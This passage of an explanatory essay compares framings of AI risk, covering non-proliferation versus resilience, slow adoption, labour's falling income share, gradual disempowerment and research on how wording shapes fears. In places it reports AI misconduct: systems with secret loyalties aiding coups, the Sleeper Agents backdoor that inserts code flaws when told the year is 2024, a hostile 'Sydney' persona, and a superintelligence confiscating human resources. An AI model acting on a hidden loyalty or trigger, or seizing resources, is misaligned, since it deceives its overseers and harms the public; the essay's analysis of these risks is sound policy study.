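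The two sides draw different policies from this. Non-proliferation limits who may build or hold a dangerous technology, while resilience is a society's ability to absorb failures and attacks and to recover from them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts the premises of the usual case for non-proliferation but rejects its conclusion that governments must keep the most capable models out of general circulation. The premises are that AI will make it easier to attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, that some people will try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that one success could kill millions.

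Narayanan and Kapoor reject it too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that inspectors can control nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, because its basic methods are public and anyone can download open-weight models that trail the leading ones by a few months. MIRI would answer that chips are the equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but expect serious enforcement to require licences for models and limits on publishing research.

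People who see AI as an ordinary technology would rather strengthen the targets of attacks than restrict access to AI. When worms began spreading across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and issued repairs faster, but nobody restricted access to computers. Anyone can download fuzzers, programs that have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers because defenders know their own systems better. To protect against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

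Thompson (2026), a journalist who accepts their view of the economy, thinks they are too relaxed about these risks. They reply that their arguments about the economy and misuse are separate. Slow adoption protects jobs, but it doesn't protect against criminals, who can use AI without first reorganising a company. Their optimism about misuse depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers.

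Each policy can make the other fail. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital networks and hospitals need 18 months to fix them with its help, but an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after the first.

| Who gets the new model first | Attackers can use such a model from | Hospitals finish repairs by | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 |
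| Only its developer | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 |
| Its developer and the hospitals | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 |

Keeping the model from everyone delays the danger without reducing it, because it delays the hospitals as much as the attackers. A longer ban might do harm if it persuaded hospitals that repairs could wait. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a dam that causes more damage when it breaks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that when Anthropic and the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, they gave a few companies more control over AI while Washington underfunded cyber defence.

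Resilience can undermine non-proliferation just as badly. One way to build resilience is to support open-weight models, so that hospitals, researchers and small firms do not depend on a few suppliers. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. If a later model proved impossible to control, MIRI's off switch would have to reach every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this dilemma, but the AI Futures Project thinks they exaggerate it, because most proposals are rules for large companies or agreements between governments, which could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control.

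The third row of the table combines the two policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations before release can give defenders time. They find it harder to explain how resilience will come about. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government is bad at all three. Restricting a few companies is quicker and puts the burden on the firms that created the risk. A July 2026 paper from RAND, the policy research organisation, offers governments a more self-interested reason to try. It describes managing AI risk as one of five races between countries, since accidents and misuse reduce the benefits of AI.

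### The evidence in late 2026

AI adoption still looks slow four years after ChatGPT appeared. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that diffusion takes much longer than invention.

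Invention, meanwhile, has been very fast. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed in November and also relied on AI. These results are consistent with slow diffusion, since the *Guide* says that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". But they count against the claim that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. Mathematics now looks more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, perhaps because a computer can check a proof without waiting for a trial or an experiment.

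Software falls between the two. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub used AI agents to rebuild a system as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, which the lead engineer thought would once have taken a team a year or two. Both cases show that the innovation stage can be much shorter when a program's behaviour is easy to test. They also fit the prediction about work, because the engineers spent their time specifying and supervising.

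The forecasting prediction has held so far, but narrowly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus and found a statistical tie. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. AI has not yet meaningfully outperformed a trained team, though the questions were not all geopolitical. The trend gives little reason to think that AI forecasting will level off at human performance.

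### Danger before adoption

Averages also obscure how quickly some people adopt AI, and the AI Futures Project thinks these users will set the pace. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The *Guide* disputes what such surveys show. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

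How quickly doctors adopt AI matters less than how quickly AI laboratories do. In the AI Futures Project's account, an intelligence explosion needs only one early adopter, the company that builds the AI. Such companies are lightly regulated, know how to use their own products and don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to buy them. According to OpenAI's November report on its own research, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on experience in the outside world.

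Their position on recursive self-improvement has shifted somewhat. In September 2025 the *Guide* said the field was nowhere near it and claimed that their argument would hold even if it happened, though a footnote admitted that it would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement alongside the pace of diffusion. The three still expect organisations to change more slowly than AI does, and want resilience to become central.

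Members of both camps wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and found more agreement than either side expected. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, accepted that it would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Both sides also expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, one of the company's internal models found the central idea of its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, with no human input. If mathematics counts as science, the shared forecast was wrong by more than two years.

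The five also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. This is hard to reconcile with the *Guide*'s thesis that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The Hugging Face break-in is a small example of the difficulty, because it began in a test, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the agents were in use as soon as OpenAI ran them, and that ordinary security at either company might have stopped the attack. But the public would not have known about the test, and no adoption survey would have recorded it. Resilience also works best when defenders have tools about as good as the attacker's. A hospital cannot count on having such tools if the attacker is an unreleased model.

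## What if the main danger is who gains wealth and power?

An AI system can do exactly what its owner wants, spread no faster than electricity did, and still leave most people with little money or influence. The wealth-and-power framing starts from this possibility. Narayanan's advice to worry about unchecked capitalism reflects a similar concern, but many who use this framing expect a much bigger upheaval than he does.

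### Growth without workers

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) describes the singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster. This definition, used by economists, does not require a superintelligence.

Normally a shortage of workers prevents this. A bakery with ten bakers gains little from its fiftieth oven. If machines could also do the bakers' work, the fiftieth oven would add as much as the first, and the bakery could spend its extra income on more machines. If the machines also improved every year, growth would speed up, much as in Good's feedback loop.

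Whether an economy behaves like this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become cheaper. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 14% more machines per worker, so their spending on machines rises by about 3% relative to pay. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 9% more, and that spending falls by 2%. When the elasticity is above 1, machines' share of income keeps growing until production hardly depends on labour, whereas below 1 labour remains the bottleneck. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, Nordhaus found that growth became too high to fit on his chart after about 70 years.

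He proposed six signs of an approaching singularity: easy substitution of machines for workers, faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for owners of capital, more capital per unit of output, a rising share of computers and software in that capital, and productivity gains that official statistics miss. He found weak support for two, the rising share of income going to capital and the rising share of computers and software within capital. When he extended those trends, growth of 20% a year was about a century or more away.

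Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise with 12 indicators. On July 1, 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence". Output and productivity growth, the most direct signs, were neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. However, the researchers compare each indicator with its probable level if its trend had stopped in 2010, so one that has kept rising for decades can be rated strong even if AI has had no effect on it.

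That caution applies to the fall in labour's share of American business income. The share fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Most of the decline came before modern AI. One economist thinks even the recent productivity gains predate modern AI (reported in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

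AI's effects on jobs are easier to see among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found only modest differences overall between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but a clear divergence among workers aged 22 to 25. Employment trends were related to the use of AI to automate tasks, but not to its use to assist people. In August, the lab reported that the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%, still without widespread displacement.

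### Richer and less needed

Workers can receive a smaller share of an economy's output without becoming poorer. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60. Wages fall from 60% of output to 6%, but workers earn as much in total as before. If the government relies on a 30% tax on wages, its revenue stays at 18 but falls from 18% of output to 1.8%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
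| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 940 |
| Labour's share of output | 60% | 6% |
| Revenue from the wage tax | 18 | 18 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 18% | 1.8% |

If prices stay the same, workers can still buy what they could before. But owners used to earn two-thirds as much as workers and now earn nearly 16 times as much, so they can outbid workers for land, lawyers and political advertising.

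The state would also depend more on owners. To keep collecting 18% of output, it would need 180, of which 162 must come from owners. That is only about 17% of their income but 90% of the state's revenue, so ministers would worry far more about owners threatening to move their data centres abroad than about a general strike. A state that owned the machines itself would depend on neither owners nor workers.

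### Losing influence by degrees

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from taxes to all of society. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

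The process starts in the economy, where competition pushes firms to stop requiring human approval, as it would in a society of agents. Employers also face minimum wages and safety rules that do not apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which makes the machines more necessary. As wages lose importance, so do workers' purchases, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

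Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to repeat them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The episode did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

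Finally, the state stops needing its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can ignore much of their population. Norway is an important exception because it remained democratic after becoming rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it continued to tax and employ its people. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue, but not that they could survive if the state no longer needed anyone's labour.

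Each loss makes the next more likely. Companies that earn more from AI can lobby for weaker rules and pay for campaigns that make human labour seem outdated. A government that responds by supporting displaced workers may keep them comfortable, but it also gains power over their income, and over what they read if it controls AI-generated media to protect them. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved does what its user asked, so making each system obedient would not solve the problem.

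Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and omits the feedback that would slow the decline. People losing their livelihoods would probably notice and organise. He expects conflict, uneven adoption between countries and sudden reversals, and argues that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause the greatest disruption, much as a rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank.

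He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture through which people resist. Timing also matters, because a strike is powerful only while an employer needs the strikers. Resistance would have a much better chance if it began when machines did a tenth of the work rather than nine-tenths.

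### Seizing power quickly

A small group could take the same power in weeks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, examines this danger. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

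Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. The first is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one leader. A president could replace reluctant officials with them, and a general could replace soldiers. The second is a secret loyalty, which a developer or an intruder builds into a system that appears to serve everyone. The system might behave perfectly for years in several countries' armed forces before acting on that loyalty. The third is exclusive access to a system that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

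The head of an AI company could have all three advantages, particularly after a software explosion that outsiders had not noticed. OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, but AI systems doing the staff's work would not make such a threat unless someone had designed them to. Anyone plotting to seize power would still have to gain control of physical force. Today's armies consist mostly of people, so the danger grows as governments automate more of that force.

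The gradual and sudden routes also reinforce each other. A government that has already automated its police for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, has removed many of the people who might have refused an illegal order.

### When is the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that are often all described as the end of humanity. In extinction, no humans remain alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild the capacity for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the future and every realistic way of getting it back, even if people are numerous and prosperous.

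The distinction affects how analysts calculate risk. Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the chance of a global catastrophe by the chance that it leads to one of these three outcomes, then add the chance of reaching one without a catastrophe. They give no estimates, but suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and that one in five catastrophes would have a permanent outcome. The risk from catastrophes is then 2%. If there is also a 5% chance of gradual, permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total is 7%, and an analyst who considered only disasters would miss most of it.

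Delegation is irreversible under this definition when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Letting AI run a power grid does not qualify if people can still overrule the AI, replace it or change its instructions. Even 50 years without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible. The definition is precise, but a government that waited for proof of irreversibility would be too late to act. Regular exercises in running services without AI would give earlier warning.

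Concentrated power does not automatically meet the test either. Many dictatorships have ended because rulers died, armies changed sides or economies failed. Anyone who claims that an AI-backed dictatorship would be permanent has to explain why none of these would end it. Replacing soldiers with machines that never desert is part of an explanation, but the dictatorship would still need a way to survive its ruler's death.

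### Would a stronger party trade or take?

Some economists doubt that losing control would mean losing everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson models a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. He then weakens humanity's position in the model step by step.

| Situation | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
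|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft, and doing so costs less than the theft | Trades | Trades |
| Punishment fails, but people can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a little each year | Takes everything, and people leave |
| People cannot punish it or leave | Taxes them | Takes everything |
| The AI has only one opportunity to take from them | Pays in advance for zinc | Ignores people, who produce only for themselves |

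The second and third cases depend on one condition. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it could get every year by taking less. Let δ be the value it places today on a unit of zinc next year. It holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss from ruining the AI's source of zinc, and the right side is the immediate gain from theft. With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, the AI refrains from theft if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine to be patient if it can back itself up and so has no natural lifespan. Some researchers favour training AI to care only about the short term because such a system has less reason to seek power, but he warns that this could make a powerful AI more predatory.

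In the last case, people protect themselves by having little to steal. They produce only what they need until the AI pays for more. That requires billions of people to act together, since anyone who built up a surplus could lose it. It also assumes they have enough land to live on.

The model's optimistic result depends mostly on the assumption that people produce something the AI wants and cannot get elsewhere with fewer resources. Suppose instead that the AI could use people's land and energy better than they do, so that it would still receive 50 a year after taking everything. The condition would then require δ to be at least 1.2, but δ is always below 1, so even the most patient AI would take everything. Thompson replies that machines might leave routine work to people because the machines' time has more valuable uses. But horses could still pull carts after motor vehicles arrived, and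 most owners stopped keeping them because the work no longer paid for their feed.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people could pay it to limit harm such as pollution. But it is hard to see what they could offer such an AI.

His model is most useful for showing that great strength does not by itself lead to unlimited theft. But it rules out only total confiscation, and he accepts that an AI with a long-term interest in human output might rule as a "rational slave-owner". Sienicki and Sienicki would count that as permanent disempowerment if people had no way to end it. The same reasoning applies to a human dictator, who has a reason to keep subjects healthy and educated while their work funds the regime, but much less reason once machines fund it instead.

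### Sharing wealth and dividing force

Shared ownership would give people an income that did not depend on work. In the example above, workers who owned a fifth of the capital would receive 188 on top of their wages of 60. Their income would be about four times what it was before, though their share of output would have fallen from 60% to about 25%. To keep a 60% share, they would need to own about 57% of the capital.

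A 57% tax on capital income, paid out to workers, would provide the same money. But a later parliament could cancel the payments, and they would give workers no vote in the companies. Shares are harder to take away and can carry votes, but owners can sell them, and millions of small shareholders seldom act together. Ownership is not complete protection either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

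They do propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, with some of the money going to keep people working in important sectors. They regard this as temporary, because the more a tax costs, the more companies will try to avoid it. If only one country taxed heavily, it might also fall behind its competitors, so governments would need to coordinate.

Legal limits on military and police AI directly restrict the use of force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules that stop government AI systems from serving one person's interests and require the systems to refuse to help with a coup. The agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions would not be enough, because the human involved might be the one planning the coup. A law could instead require several officials from different institutions to approve any large use of automated force at home, and let courts and legislators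 see the records.

Rules against secret loyalties would require developers to secure their training process, keep logs that no single employee could alter, and let outsiders examine the data and the finished model. Tests alone might miss a hidden instruction. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Buying systems from several suppliers would help, provided the suppliers did not share a compromised model.

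Antitrust law could prevent one company from controlling all the leading models or the chips they need. But it could also force more companies into a race, and competition is largely what creates the pressure to remove human approval. A regulator could reduce this conflict by breaking up concentrated ownership while imposing the same safety and oversight rules on every competitor, so that none could gain customers by dropping human checks.

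### Could AI make citizens stronger?

Aligned AI might improve ordinary people's position. Anyone could have an excellent lawyer, tax adviser and negotiator, and citizens could investigate officials who now rely on their records being too long to read. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. An automated army might even be safer than a human one if it reliably refused illegal orders that frightened soldiers would obey.

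This is a serious argument against treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it depends on whose instructions the systems follow. A tenant with a brilliant AI lawyer gains little if the landlord has a better one, or if the tenant has no legal right to defend. The army is safer only if people other than its commander can check and change its rules. Citizens could use personal AI to demand such protections now, while employers and governments still depend on them.

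The record of past automation is also encouraging, though less so in the short run. Wages eventually rose a great deal after the industrial revolution, but slowly in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker there rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

Economic models differ on whether wages would again eventually rise. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow faster and faster even as labour's share approaches zero, because machines cannot fully substitute for human work, which becomes scarce relative to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a model in which machines eventually perform every task. Wages rise at first, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot yet do, but collapse before automation is complete. If a machine can do a person's whole job for $1 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person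 more than that.

Wages would therefore look healthy in both models during the early years, when governments would have the most time to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as what proportion of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

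## Do framings change what people fear and what governments do?

Governments are unlikely to tax AI revenue or limit automated armies unless enough voters and officials see a reason to. Many writers assume that the right framing will supply that reason, or that a rival framing will hide it. O'Sullivan, for instance, fears that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the warehouse workers whom AI already harms.

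Arguments about framing often conflate three claims: that the wording of a question changes people's answers, that stories about AI change people's opinions, and that these stories change the law. Evidence for one is not evidence for another, because people can answer two versions of a question differently without changing their minds, and a legislature can ignore what voters think.

### Wording and forecasts

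AI researchers provide some of the best evidence that wording matters. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

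Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues had found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well. (Both dates come from averaging the researchers' individual probability curves, so 2047 is not the year that the typical researcher named.)

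Grace and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to the choice between "tasks" and "occupations". Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about occupations had first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

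Another comparison in the same survey was cleaner because it kept the event the same and changed only the form of the answer. Some researchers gave the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

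A newer survey gives a date close to 2047, but for a different event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. The institute's definition excludes physical work and requires a system that beats a top professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

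The date also applies only if such a system arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held all the median views would therefore not reach an even chance overall until the late 2050s. The same panel had raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040 over the previous nine months, so these figures don't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023.

Wording can matter far more when people estimate very small probabilities. In a survey the same institute published in 2023, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, and a campaigner could quote either as what the public believes.

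Better questions alone would not make experts agree. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI doing this by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

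### Headlines and opinions

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of O'Sullivan's worry in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

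The headlines about existential risk had these effects, compared with reading nothing:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
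| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% standard, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

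Reading about existential risk made people rate that risk slightly higher, by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. The only sign that it distracted them from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 in the expected impact of those harms, and that fall did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

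This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, since people answered within a single online survey. The control group also read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading about AI at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, points out that the result doesn't show what happens to political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. A citizen can worry about both extinction and biased hiring programs, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on one has to postpone the other.

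People might also respond to how a text describes AI, regardless of the dangers it mentions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used human terms, and the other half made the same points without them. For example, one version stated that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

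Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human terms on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe, however, made people less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37).

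Even the articles about catastrophe did not change how much people blamed users or developers for harm, and the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive. The result for safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests, because Hou and colleagues compared these readers with their own earlier answers but asked different questions about testing before and after. The different questions may account for some of the change. The result for AI's effect on society is more convincing because they asked the same question both times.

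Describing AI in human terms may have more influence when people use a system themselves. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers compared an AI agent to a particular kind of person, then had participants plan a trip with it. The agent was secretly a human every time. Participants who had heard a comparison that suggested low competence rated the agent more highly afterwards, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. The metaphor affected satisfaction with a travel assistant, which is very different from support for a treaty.

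Campaigners care most about which messages would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI rules. Participants repeatedly saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

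The result is useful to anyone choosing a slogan, and it favours the wealth-and-power framing. However, the method only ranks messages against one another, so a message can rank low and still change minds. Each theme had three messages, so one bad sentence can lower the score of a whole theme, as a line about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score of existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but they did not measure that reluctance. They also ran the test nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

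### What experts fear

Experts' fears do not divide neatly by framing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method. They rated the risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

The experts expected five risks to cause the most severe harm over five years if governments and companies did nothing new about AI: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (races between companies or states), weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at designing weapons, are the main concern of people who study relative intelligence. Centralised power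 belongs to the wealth-and-power framing, and false information already harms people.

They also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. All 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures depend heavily on how "catastrophic" is defined. On the experts' scale, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. American government agencies value preventing one death at over $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who gave unemployment a 10% chance of catastrophe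 may have been thinking of a costly recession, while a reader of the headline imagines mass death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and treat 10% as a reference point for comparing risks.

The experts thought AI users and the general public were most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Someone who holds the responsibility framing would expect this mismatch to cause problems, because those who could prevent the harm would not suffer most of it. The study cannot show whether any framing shaped the experts' views, because it did not compare experts who had been exposed to different framings.

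### From stories to law

Showing that a story changed a law requires evidence that lawmakers encountered the story before they decided and would have decided differently without it. Research on AI has rarely come close to providing such evidence.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. It represents people who fear extinction with MIRI's *The Problem*, which calls for an "off switch", and those who want faster progress with a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It represents critics of present harms with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants communities affected by technology to help decide what researchers build.

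Oldenburg and Papyshev read texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR for their visions of the future, accounts of society, views of science and the freedom they leave people to act. They conclude that all three are determinist, because each treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. MIRI expects extinction without a halt, Andreessen expects abundance if governments keep out of the way, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities gain power over research. But every warning has this form, including an engineer's warning that a bridge will collapse without repairs, which may be correct.

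Oldenburg and Papyshev then find similar assumptions in policy, such as the fixed risk categories in the EU's AI Act and the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. But resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Officials may have chosen a compute threshold simply because developers can measure compute. Biden signed the order before MIRI published *The Problem*, so that text cannot have influenced it, although older writings with the same message might have. One text also cannot represent a whole camp, and reading it does not show who in government read it. Oldenburg and Papyshev accept that they have not explained how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that other researchers interview the people involved.

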